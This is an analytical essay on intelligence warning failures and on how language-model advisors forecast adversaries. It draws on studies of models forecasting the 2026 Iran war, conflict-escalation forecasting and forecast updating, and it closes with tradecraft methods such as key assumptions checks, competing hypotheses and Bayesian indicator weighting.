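The same bias affects stories about ignored dissenters. Siman-Tov and the sergeant in Unit 8200 were right, but nobody has counted the lieutenants and sergeants who warned just as firmly of attacks that never came. Without that count, we don't know how often listening to dissenters would lead to a false alarm. Successful warnings can also go uncounted, because an enemy who sees the defenders prepare may call off the attack, making the warning look mistaken.

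Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the evidence. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told only some of them how the event had ended. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more probable than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know. They also judged different details to be relevant, depending on which ending they had heard.

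Official inquiries are prone to the same effect. The Israeli military concluded that "in hindsight" Hamas had systematically used deception to reinforce the belief that it did not want war, according to a summary of the military's findings quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Some of that deception is well documented. But once investigators know that an attack followed, every conciliatory act over several years can look like part of the plot, including any that were sincere at the time.

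Case histories are still useful because they show that certain failures can happen, such as relying on an indicator that belongs to an outdated model or taking a silent sensor as a sign that the enemy is inactive. A designer can check an AI advisor for each of these. But the histories cannot show how often such failures happen or how many disasters a given reform would have prevented. For example, Hanauer and Connell criticize Israel's limited use of structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's assumptions and reasoning explicit. The criticism is reasonable, but a single failure without the techniques is not evidence that they work.

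### Grading warnings by degree

Hindsight also encourages people to label warnings as successes or failures, usually by whether the disaster occurred. Ikani, a scholar of intelligence at Leiden University, proposes grading warnings separately on three dimensions instead. The analytical dimension is whether the warning was accurate and timely, and the process dimension is whether it reached the people who could act on it. The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do, which can include rejecting it on its merits. Each dimension receives one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure.

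Ikani tries the scheme on three cases, using 23 public records along with secondary accounts.

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 (EU warnings) | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

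The American case shows most clearly why analysis should be graded separately from the handling of warnings. US agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic National Committee's network. An FBI agent called the committee and was transferred to the help desk. The staff member who eventually took the warning doubted that the caller was from the FBI, and the committee took another nine months to cooperate fully. Calling this an "intelligence failure" would lead reformers to retrain the analysts, even though the analysts had done their job.

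The British case most closely resembles the problem of an outdated model. Planners had expected a pandemic for years and ranked it among the gravest risks to the country, but they prepared for influenza. They rated new infectious diseases as less dangerous and took their assumptions about how a virus would spread from a strategy written in 2011. This shows that a general warning can be correct even when the model behind it is wrong about the details that determine what to do.

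The scheme distinguishes between cases above that resemble each other. In 1973, parts of Israeli intelligence recognized the danger, but senior officers blocked or discounted their warnings, and political leaders repeatedly questioned the official estimate. In 2023, the analysis itself was mostly wrong, and the few correct warnings stopped well below the top. Before the invasion of Ukraine, American warnings reached Paris and Berlin in good time, and the failure there was political. An AI advisor with better forecasts might have helped with the analysis in 2023, but it would have helped the French and Germans much less, because they already had a correct forecast and did not trust its source.

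The typology has limits. Ikani chose the three cases to illustrate it, and even a grader who knows the outcome has to decide whether a delay was "minor" or "noticeable", so two graders could easily differ by a step. More fundamentally, the grades cover only warnings of real threats, from good warning to none. The table has no obvious place for RYAN, a program that may have failed by giving too much warning of an attack that nobody was preparing. A complete scorecard for a warning system would also need to include its false alarms.

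## How language models forecast adversaries that break pattern

A fair test of language models' forecasts needs a crisis that began after their training stopped, because their training data includes how past surprises ended. The war that the United States and Israel started against Iran on February 28, 2026 was such a crisis, and Iran's recent behavior could be used to build an adversary model. During a twelve-day war in June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran responded by firing missiles at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar, and gave advance warning to keep casualties low.

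Iran did not show the same restraint in 2026, so a forecast that it would was badly wrong. American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei on the first day. Iran attacked American bases and allies across the region and began blocking the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed.

### Eleven moments in a war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, March 2026) tested five models on this war: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. The researchers chose 11 points in time, from February 27, the day before the strikes, to March 6, when Iran apologized to neighboring countries, and wrote three to five questions with checkable answers for each, 42 in all. The questions included whether Iran would retaliate militarily and whether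 the United Kingdom would join the fighting.

With each question, the models received news from 12 outlets, published between February 1 and the question's date. The number of articles grew from 158 at the first date to 1,787 at the last, and the researchers dropped the oldest once the text reached 480,000 characters. They left in duplicates and contradictory reports, as a working analyst would find them. Each model answered each question once and ended with a probability, which two of the researchers recorded by hand. The researchers counted an event as having happened if it had occurred by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week after the question's date.

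The score for each answer is one minus the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A model that gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.80 if the event happens and 0.20 if it does not. Always answering 50% would score 0.50. The average across all models and questions was 0.72. GPT-5.4 scored lowest, at 0.63, and Qwen and Gemini tied for highest, at 0.75.

That ranking is less informative than it looks because this score, unlike the log score, rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.58 and one who says 100% averages 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the score, so GPT-5.4 may have come last partly because its forecasts were cautious. They report no comparison with human forecasters or a simple rule. Many of the questions were about whether the war would spread or intensify, and it did in its first weeks, so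 a rule that always predicted escalation could also have scored well.

The models did best, at 0.79, on the economic effects of attacks on oil and gas facilities. They averaged 0.67 both on whether the war would draw in other countries or cross new thresholds and on what political leaders would do. This is roughly what Balakrishnan and colleagues hoped for when they suggested using AI to trace the consequences of a shock. But the economic result is based on only nine questions, and it is easier to predict that gas prices will rise when Qatar stops producing gas than to predict what a new supreme leader will decide.

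### Rejecting the June 2025 pattern

At the second point, dated February 28, the researchers asked whether the American and Israeli strikes would grow into a broader campaign. Several models wrote that the June war was now a poor guide. Claude called this the "June 2025 Template" problem and wrote that Iran, having survived one American attack, had lost its fear of total war. Gemini also wrote that Iran's leaders had moved past their earlier caution. On average, the models put the chance of a broader campaign at 73% and the chance of Iranian retaliation at 88%.

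An AI advisor should do this when the conditions behind an old pattern no longer hold, but the models may not have worked it out for themselves. In its answer on retaliation, Claude credited the argument to analysts in the articles it had received, including one in the magazine *Responsible Statecraft*. Passing on a good argument is useful, but it depends on someone having published the argument first. The advisor in the border dispute might have no such article to read, since few journalists follow changes of mood in a small neighbor's cabinet.

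Claude's answer on retaliation also shows that later news had leaked into the test. It mentions Iranian missile strikes on bases in five countries and the appointment of Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader, which the study dates to March 3. The leak may have occurred because news sites often update articles under their original timestamps. Claude's 95% for retaliation therefore partly reflected news that retaliation had begun, so its rejection of the June pattern is weaker evidence of foresight than it first appears. The other four models received the same articles, but their answers to this question still discuss American strikes as a possibility, and they put the chance of retaliation between 80% and 90%.

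### Restraint in a new form

The models stopped using the June war as a template, but several kept its underlying assumption that Iran would limit its response to avoid a war it could not survive. GPT-5.4 expected "calibrated retaliation", strong enough to deter further attacks but limited enough to keep the war under control. It considered a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz less likely because that would hurt Iran's own economy. Claude estimated a 20–35% chance of full closure, even though its articles already reported Iranian missiles landing across the Gulf.

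One such miss does not discredit a model, and the reasoning behind the forecast is more revealing than the number. GPT-5.4 cited what Iranian doctrine "historically favors" to support its view, and the economic argument assumed that Iran's leaders still weighed consequences like a government that expected to be in power the next year. French intelligence similarly misjudged how Putin saw the consequences of invading Ukraine in 2022.

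The models produced a better explanation within a day or so of the change. At the time point dated March 1, after attacks on a refinery and a tanker, Qwen wrote that Iran saw the conflict as existential and would use the strait as leverage even if its own exports suffered. This is good analysis, but it came too late to warn a user because Iran had already started to block the strait.

The models also sometimes overestimated escalation. After strikes damaged the Natanz nuclear facility, the researchers asked whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The scores imply that the models gave this an average chance of 82%, and Gemini 95%, but Iran had not withdrawn when the study closed. This was the worst result on any of the 42 questions. The question's wording may explain some of the error. Claude wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely, yet its score implies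 a probability of 66%, perhaps because it also counted partial steps.

### Reports of progress

On February 27, American and Iranian negotiators had just met in Geneva, and Omani mediators spoke of significant progress. The United States had meanwhile assembled its largest force in the region since 2003. The researchers asked whether it would strike Iran and, separately, whether it might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The published scores imply these probabilities:

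| Model | The US strikes Iran | The US puts sanctions or diplomacy first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 65% |

Gemini's figures are hard to reconcile, even though a government can try diplomacy in March and bomb in April. Gemini described the buildup as preparation for war when asked about strikes, and as a way to extract a deal when asked about diplomacy. GPT-5.4 made a similar switch and cited the progress in Geneva. Each model received the two questions separately, so nothing prompted it to compare its answers. Claude was more consistent and wrote both times that a deployment of this size had created its own momentum.

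The decision was Washington's, but Tehran would have needed to forecast it, and some of these models would have wrongly reassured Tehran on the eve of the attack. Reports of progress are poor evidence in such a case because negotiators who are close to a deal report progress, but negotiators whose governments are about to go to war may do so too, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The likelihood ratio may be close to one, as it was for Egypt's call-ups in 1973.

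A week later the models gave less weight to a conciliatory signal. Iran had apologized to its neighbors, and its intelligence service was rumored to have approached the CIA about a ceasefire. On average, the models put the chance that the fighting would begin to ease at only about 23%, and it did not ease before the study closed. Claude's reasoning was that nobody in Tehran had clear authority to negotiate and that anyone who tried would look like a traitor. The models' input by then also included a week of war reporting, which made them less likely to predict peace.

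### The length of the war

The researchers also asked the models at every point how and when the conflict would end. They did not score the answers, but we can compare them with later events. In the first days, Claude expected a ceasefire framework within two to eight weeks, and Qwen and Kimi expected the fighting to ease within two to six. By March 6, Qwen and Kimi expected a pause in four to eight weeks. The first ceasefire began on April 8, less than six weeks into the war and within all of these ranges. GPT-5.4's final estimate of two to four weeks was slightly too short.

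The models were less successful at predicting what would follow. Claude's last forecast was that a formal framework would be in place within 12 weeks, but the two governments took nearly 15 weeks to sign a memorandum to end the war, on June 17. The ceasefire collapsed three weeks later, on July 8, after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, and the war was still going on in early December. Gemini had predicted that hostilities would cease within three to six months. GPT-5.4, Qwen and Kimi had predicted a frozen conflict in the long run, which is closer to what happened, though Iran was still striking American forces in the region in late November.

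### A new leadership or a new situation

Bucy (2026), a former CIA analyst of Iran, argues in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* that the old pattern did not return because Ali Khamenei's natural caution had held back the military hardliners, and the strikes removed that restraint. The airstrike that killed Khamenei also wounded his son Mojtaba and killed Mojtaba's wife. Power then shifted to the commanders around Mojtaba. According to Bucy, the survivors probably consider themselves "dead men walking", so threats to kill them no longer deter them. They have also concluded that caution gains them nothing and that they will be safe only if they make attacking Iran too damaging for the attacker.

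Bucy writes that the White House expected a war of a few weeks and has been confused ever since by "crazy" Iranian behavior. If Bucy's argument is right, the United States helped make its own model of its adversary outdated, much as if the patrolling state in the border dispute had killed the neighbor's cautious president and kept using his record to make forecasts.

The argument is plausible but hard to test. Bucy concedes that reading Iran's leaders is more art than science, and he infers their mindset largely from the actions it is supposed to explain. The timing also suggests that new leaders explain only part of Iran's behavior. Iran began blocking the strait on the day Khamenei died, before it had chosen a successor, and Khamenei himself had warned on February 1 that an American attack would start a regional war. An old rule, such as "hold nothing back if the regime's survival is at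 stake", could explain Iran's actions on the first day. A change of leaders better explains why Iran resumed attacking ships after signing a memorandum.

Other writers agree that different people now run Iran but disagree on how to describe the change. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, reports that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power and that hardliners closer to him are rising, among them Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards. An analysis from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, emphasizes a generational change, in which the founders of the Islamic Republic have given way to people who learned from the war with Iraq in the 1980s to value military strength and the survival of the state. Such a shift takes years, so it must have been well under way before the strikes.

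An analyst has to choose between these accounts to decide how to use the old data. If Iran followed the same rule throughout, its record remains useful as long as the analyst separates threats to the regime from lesser provocations. But if the strikes put different people in charge, decades of Ali Khamenei's decisions are much weaker evidence of what Iran will do next. The language models did take the succession into account. When the researchers asked whether the new leadership would escalate rather than negotiate, the models put the probability of escalation at 79% on average, mainly because an untested leader under attack cannot risk looking weak.

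### What is known about AI's part in the war

The published evidence on AI in the Iran war concerns targeting, although some commentary blames AI for misjudging Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped bring the number of targets struck to 13,000 after a month. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the systems generate as many targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. On this account, the mistake was the leaders' own assumption that speed and scale would win the war.

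The worst known error was a strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day, which killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. An outdated record of what a building contains is a grave fault in a targeting system, but it is different from a wrong forecast of what Iran's government would do.

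*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration said in a federal lawsuit that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* credits AI with speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and warns that analysts must know when to question a recommendation. The report that commanders used Claude for intelligence assessments and simulated battles comes closest to forecasting. But none of these accounts contains an AI forecast of how Iran would respond, so they cannot show whether one existed or, if it did, whether it was wrong or was right and ignored.

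### Forecasting from a country's name

The models in the Iran study had abundant news to work with, but *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) gave two older models almost no information. The prompt named a country and a 30-day period, and the model had to predict whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level. The 660 test cases, 30 for each of 22 countries, came from the most recent part of a record running from 2020 to early 2026. Deaths passed the threshold in 132 cases, or 20%.

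A model that always predicted calm would be right 80% of the time on this test and would be useless for warning. Nemkova therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of warnings that were correct, with recall, the share of escalations that received a warning:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect forecaster has an F1 of 1. A rule that always predicts escalation has an F1 of 0.333, because its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.20.

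| Forecaster | F1 | F1 with event counts added |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.402 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.374 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 | 0.168 |
| Always predict escalation | 0.333 | not tested |

A logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, performed best. Its 11 inputs described recent violence, such as total deaths and whether they were rising, but did not identify the country. All the results were weak, including the regression's. It missed four in ten escalations, and the published rates imply that it issued about 256 warnings, of which 78 were correct.

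The language models failed more systematically. Nemkova ranked the countries by how many English-language news articles appeared for each violent event or protest, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. For the four with the most (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120. It was right 115 times and missed all five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel in October 2023. The regression predicted all five but also raised about 17 false alarms.

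Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. An advisor that does this cannot detect a change in a neighbor's behavior, because its answer depends only on which country the neighbor is. But the test gave the models only a name and a date, which partly explains their constant answers.

A second experiment partly addresses this objection. Nemkova added the number of conflict events in each of three earlier months to the prompt, and both models got worse overall. GPT-4o now caught three of the four escalations in Iran but still missed the one in Israel. Its F1 score across all countries fell by half, to well below the score of the rule that always predicts escalation. Nemkova attributes the decline to how the models interpret numbers, since 200 events over three months may mean something very different in one country than in another.

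The comparison with the regression is still unequal. The regression had death counts from the weeks just before the forecast, while the language models had only event counts from an earlier period. Escalation in this test means deaths exceed a recent baseline, and the regression's inputs included a two-week baseline. Nemkova acknowledges that richer evidence might help the language models. The unequal inputs could explain why the regression won, but not why a language model did worse with some evidence than with none.

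These results are weak evidence about a 2026 advisor. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Nemkova did not test models that reason at length before answering, or prompts with worked examples or retrieved news. The most striking finding, GPT-4o's zero recall for those countries, is based on only five escalations, so one correct warning would have raised recall to 20%.

The Iran study suggests that forecasts have improved. GPT-4o, given only the country's name, predicted calm for Iran every time, while GPT-5.4, given hundreds of articles, put the probability of an American strike on Iran at 75% and of Iranian retaliation at 80%. The two tests differ too much to show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the news. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may forecast better than those in either study.

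### Revising too little

An advisor also needs to change its forecast by the right amount when news arrives. Suppose the border advisor forecasts a 10% chance that the adversary will respond to the next patrol with force. It then learns of a troop movement that is five times as likely before a forceful response as before a quiet patrol. The odds of force should rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. An advisor that raises its forecast only to 15% has moved in the right direction, but only as far as a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 would justify.

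Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used a test called EvolveCast to measure how models revise their forecasts after reading news. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, and matched them with news that appeared while each question was open, producing 1,613 pairs. A model gave one probability without the news and then another with it. The researchers compared the change with the change in the website's combined human forecast over the same period. They did not use the final outcome for comparison because raising a probability on good evidence can be sensible even if the event never happens.

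The researchers concluded that the models often moved in the right direction but by far too little. The claim about direction is overstated. When the models stated probabilities, the best of them matched the human direction (up, down or no change) in 35% of cases, compared with about 33% for blind guessing. The best result rose to 49% when the researchers asked only for the direction. Supplying all the earlier news as well as the latest item made the two larger models worse, and showing the models the human forecast did not measurably help.

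The models may appear slow to update partly because of how their confidence was measured. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so their smallest possible revision was about ten percentage points, too large to express the paper's own example of a sensible update, from 60% to 65%. However, the results were about as poor when the researchers avoided the ten-step scale by calculating confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words.

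The larger reservation is that Yuan and colleagues tested only small, freely available models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they warn against generalizing. Leading models are far larger, and the Iran study offers only hints about whether they also revise too little. Over a week in which the war spread to nine countries, Gemini's estimate of how long the intense phase would last rose from 2–4 weeks to 4–8 weeks. GPT-5.4's estimate of the time until fighting first eased hardly changed, from 1–4 weeks to 2–4 weeks. But the researchers didn't show the models their previous answers, so these were separate forecasts, not revisions. The study also had no human forecast to indicate how much the estimates should have changed. It is therefore well supported that small models revise too little, but unsettled whether the strongest current models do.

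A revised version of the EvolveCast paper points to one possible remedy, a 2026 system by the researcher Kevin Murphy. The system keeps a written record of its current assessment and updates that record as evidence arrives, instead of adding each news item to an ever longer prompt. Users can look up the assessment from before the latest news and see how much that news changed it.

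## Stating in advance what would count against the model

Israeli officers in 2023 found a harmless explanation for each warning sign as it arrived, and the small language models in the EvolveCast test revised their forecasts far too little when they read the news. Evidence against an adversary model is easier to recognize if somebody has written down beforehand what it would look like. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based on articles for CIA analysts, adds that people who have specified which developments would change their minds find it harder to explain them away.

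The preparation has six steps:

1. Extract the assumptions on which the advisor's forecast depends.
2. Record when events last tested each assumption.
3. List rival explanations of the opponent's behavior, including an entry for whatever nobody has thought of.
4. Choose indicators that would help tell the explanations apart.
5. Estimate how probable each indicator is under each explanation.
6. Decide who will review the model, and when.

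Intelligence agencies already teach procedures for most of this. They wrote the procedures for human analysts, but people can also apply them to an AI advisor's forecast if they can find out which assumptions it depends on.

### Finding the assumptions

A key assumptions check is a group exercise for finding the premises that a judgment depends on. The *Red Team Handbook* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a US Army school that taught officers to challenge plans, gives a typical version. The group writes the current judgment where everyone can see it and lists every premise behind it, including the unstated ones. For each premise, the group asks whether the judgment needs it, how confident people are in it and what could undermine it. One of the handbook's questions, whether an assumption could have been true in the past but false now, applies directly to the problem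 of an outdated model.

For the border forecast, the result might look like this:

| Assumption behind the 10% forecast | Last real test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbor wants a trade agreement more than it wants the land | March, when it made a concession in the talks | It walks out of the talks |
| Local commanders do not use force without permission | Two years ago, when the capital punished an officer who did | An officer uses force and is promoted |
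| The neighbor cannot harass a patrol without risking its own soldiers | Never | It takes delivery of armed drones |
| Patrols keep to their usual size and route | Last week, from the patrol logs | A larger patrol, or one closer to the village |

The middle column is worth adding, although the handbook's procedure does not include it. An assumption is tested only when something happens that would have looked different if the assumption were false. The date of the last test is easy to confuse with the date somebody last repeated the assumption in a report. Two hundred patrols did not test how cautious the neighbor would be with drones, because it had none. Much of the evidence for the Israeli concept of 1973 came from 1967 and 1970, before Egypt changed its aims.

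A long list needs an order of priority. The handbook suggests numbering the assumptions, drawing a line between any two that depend on each other, and starting with the one that has the most lines. This is quick, but it doesn't account for how doubtful each assumption is. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, which presents a method from RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus for combining the work of subject experts and forecasters, prioritizes factors that are both important and uncertain. By that standard, the group should start with the drones.

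A premortem is another way to look for the same weaknesses. The handbook takes the method from the psychologist Gary Klein and applies it to military plans. People who know the plan imagine that it has already failed, and each spends several minutes alone writing down possible reasons. The leader then collects the reasons one at a time, and nobody may criticize them, even by rolling their eyes. Afterwards the group changes the plan to address each cause, makes someone responsible for each change and keeps the list for later.

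The same exercise works on a forecast with a small change of wording: "It is December, the neighbor has seized the ridge, and our last forecast was 10%. What happened?" One person might write that the neighbor had bought drones, and another that the patrols changed their route in June and nobody told the people who run the advisor. A key assumptions check could easily miss the second answer, because few people would think to list being told about such changes as an assumption.

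### Listing rival explanations

According to Heuer, most analysts start with the answer they suspect, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. They overlook how much of that evidence would support other answers equally well. He recommends that a group with varied backgrounds list every reasonable explanation before judging any of them, and combine some if there are more than about seven. The list for the border case can be short. The neighbor may be reacting to larger patrols, preparing an attack, or still following its old policy of tolerance.

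The wording of a question can rule out an explanation before anyone lists the possible ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) gives the example "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" An analyst who starts from this question takes the attack for granted and considers only its result. Someone who asks an AI advisor how the neighbor will protest against the next patrol makes the same mistake by taking the protest for granted.

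Analysts also tend to drop explanations for which they have no evidence. Heuer advises them to distinguish unproven explanations from disproved ones. In 1998 American intelligence reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. The lack of visible preparations was consistent both with India having no plans to test and with India hiding its preparations. For the same reason, Heuer would keep deception on the list of possible explanations until analysts have disproved it, or have at least searched systematically for evidence of it and found none.

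Taken literally, this advice would mean never dropping some suspicions, because a sufficiently clever deception is consistent with any evidence. The Soviet RYAN program showed how dangerous that can be. A safer rule is to keep deception on the list at a low probability and raise that probability only when something happens that deception would make more likely.

Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, contrasts a "warning mindset", which focuses on what is possible, with the more usual practice of reporting what is most likely. A list of explanations with probabilities can serve both purposes, because it keeps a 5% explanation in view without presenting it as the best one. The analytic standards set out in War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* require at least one plausible alternative for every major conclusion, along with the indicators that would show it becoming more likely.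 One alternative would not be enough for the border dispute, because a group that considered only tolerance and attack would probably mistake a nervous reaction to larger patrols for one or the other.

The list also needs an entry for "something else". Heuer cites psychological research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. Without this entry, the probabilities of the listed explanations have to add up to 100%, and one of them will look strong merely because the others look worse.

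### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Heuer developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) for difficult intelligence problems. Analysts make a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The evidence includes their own assumptions and things that have not happened but should have if one of the explanations were true.

Analysts first work across the rows, rating how consistent each item is with every explanation. Some items have no "diagnosticity", Heuer's term for the power to tell explanations apart. A doctor can tell from a fever that a patient is ill, but learns little about which illness it is. Analysts move such items to a separate list and reconsider whether they have the right explanations. They then work down the columns and try to reject explanations, so the one with the least evidence against it ranks first.

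In the remaining steps, analysts allow for the chance that their conclusion is wrong. They check whether it depends on a few pieces of evidence that could be mistaken or planted, report the likelihood of every explanation, and name future events that would show the situation developing differently than they expected.

The scoring has a serious flaw. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a common version in which ratings run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but only the negative ratings count toward the total. Suppose that, on five pieces of evidence, hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks as more likely even though four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A.

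One contradiction can outweigh a lot of support, but only if it is improbable enough under the hypothesis, and a rating of −2 does not show how improbable it is. Suppose that evidence rated 2 has a 90% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true, and that ratings of 1, 0, −1 and −2 correspond to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. If the items are independent, the chance of seeing all five is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%, under A and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 2.6%, under B. The evidence favors A by a factor of 2.5. But if the item that contradicts A had only a 1% chance of appearing under A, the evidence would favor B by a factor of four.

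Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misuse of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but few claims about what a particular government is planning are so easy to refute. They also object that "consistent" has no clear definition, and that ACH does not make analysts consider how common each explanation was to begin with. In their experiment, British analysts who used ACH were no more accurate than those who did not.

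Heuer himself called the ranking by minuses "only a rough ranking" and wrote that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. He also suggested filling each cell with the probability of seeing that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true, which removes much of the problem. Analysts can then combine these likelihoods with their starting probabilities using Bayes' rule.

### Choosing indicators

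An indicator list applies the same reasoning to things that have not happened yet. The US Army's manual on intelligence analysis, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), tells analysts to start from the event they are worried about and work backwards to the signs they would see before it. They make a separate list for each explanation and review the lists regularly. The *Red Team Handbook* adds that an indicator should be unique to its explanation, valid, observable and collectable, meaning that somebody can obtain the information. It also suggests a second list, of signs that the event is not developing.

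Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defines an indicator as a set of observable events that would be very unlikely to occur together without the thing they indicate. This definition rightly draws attention to how often the events occur when nothing is wrong. It is also hard to meet, because most events that precede an attack also happen for other reasons.

Suppose the group watching the border is considering a call-up of reservists as an indicator. It writes down a starting probability for each explanation and the chance of a call-up this month if that explanation is true. The figures are invented for illustration.

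| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of a call-up | Probability after a call-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy of tolerance | 70% | 5% | 30% |
| Reaction to larger patrols | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| Preparing an attack | 5% | 40% | 17% |
| Something else | 10% | 15% | 13% |

The last column is the product of the two figures in each row, divided by the sum of the four products, which is 11.5%. A call-up does little to distinguish an attack from a reaction to larger patrols, because it is almost equally likely under either. But it is strong evidence against the old policy, whose probability falls from 70% to 30%. The advisor's forecast of a 10% chance of force is based on years under that policy, so the call-up casts doubt on the forecast even though an attack is still unlikely.

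The "something else" row matters most when an event surprises everybody. Suppose the neighbor withdraws all its border guards overnight. The group might put the chance of this at 1% under tolerance, 1% under a reaction to patrols and 4% under an attack. If it allows a 10% chance under "something else", the probability of "something else" rises from 10% to about 49%. The allowance is arbitrary, since nobody can know what an unknown explanation predicts. Still, a rise that large is a good reason to stop adjusting the old explanations and think of new ones.

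### Combining the indicators

If the group only wants to know whether the neighbor is preparing an attack, it can treat the other three explanations as one. The average chance of a call-up under those three, weighted by their starting probabilities, is 10%. The chance of a call-up if the neighbor is preparing an attack is 40%, so the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 10%, or 4.

Two more things happen. The neighbor moves fuel to depots near the border, which the group considers three times as likely if an attack is coming. But its officers also attend the monthly meeting with their counterparts across the border, which the group considers half as likely if an attack is coming. Attack preparations started at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. The group multiplies the odds by all three ratios:

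1/19 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6/19

Odds of 6 to 19 are a probability of 6/25, or 24%.

This figure is correct only if the indicators are independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one of them does not make another more or less likely. A single mobilization order could easily produce both the call-up and the fuel movement. If it did, the fuel movement adds no further evidence, and the group should count the two as one indicator with a ratio of 4. The odds that an attack is in preparation then become 2 to 19, or about 10%. (The advisor's 10% chance of force against the next patrol is a separate estimate.) If the patrolling state has decided to suspend patrols when the chance of attack preparations reaches 20%, its decision depends on whether the two reports share a cause.

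The ratios are also uncertain. If the indicators are independent but the true ratio for the call-up is 2 or 8 instead of 4, the answer is 14% or 39%. Analysts can often count how common an indicator is in quiet times, but they may have to guess how common it is before an attack, because attacks are rare. Writing the guesses down lets a colleague dispute one number instead of the whole conclusion, though it doesn't make the guesses accurate.

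The Army's procedures avoid numbers of this kind. Both the *Red Team Handbook* and *ATP 2-33.4* tell analysts to identify the most likely explanation from the number of indicators that have changed. In the border case, that count favors an attack two to one, although the probability of an attack is at most 24%. Counting ignores starting probabilities and treats weak and strong indicators alike. The manual's advice to include as many indicators as possible also makes duplication more likely, since one order from the capital could set off half the list.

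Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a RAND paper published in May, propose combining forecasting with analytic techniques such as scenario planning and red teaming. They argue that forecasting can add probabilistic reasoning, measures of uncertainty and carefully designed questions to these techniques without replacing them. In the border case, "the neighbor is mobilizing" would become "Will the neighbor call up at least 2,000 reservists by June 30?" The group could give a probability for each explanation and check those probabilities against the answer after June 30. RAND published the paper as expert opinion, so it is not evidence that the combination improves forecasts.

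### Choosing between the techniques

If everybody accepts one forecast but nobody can say what it rests on, a key assumptions check is the place to start. According to the Army manual, it is most useful at the beginning of a project. A premortem suits a group that has already agreed on a plan or forecast and become comfortable with it. It takes little time and requires people with private doubts to write them down.

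According to the manual, ACH works well with a large amount of data and can mislead when there is too little evidence or when most of it comes from one source. An AI advisor that summarizes hundreds of articles may appear to have enough evidence even if many of those articles repeat a single report. ACH is most useful when people genuinely disagree about which explanation is right, because the table shows where they disagree.

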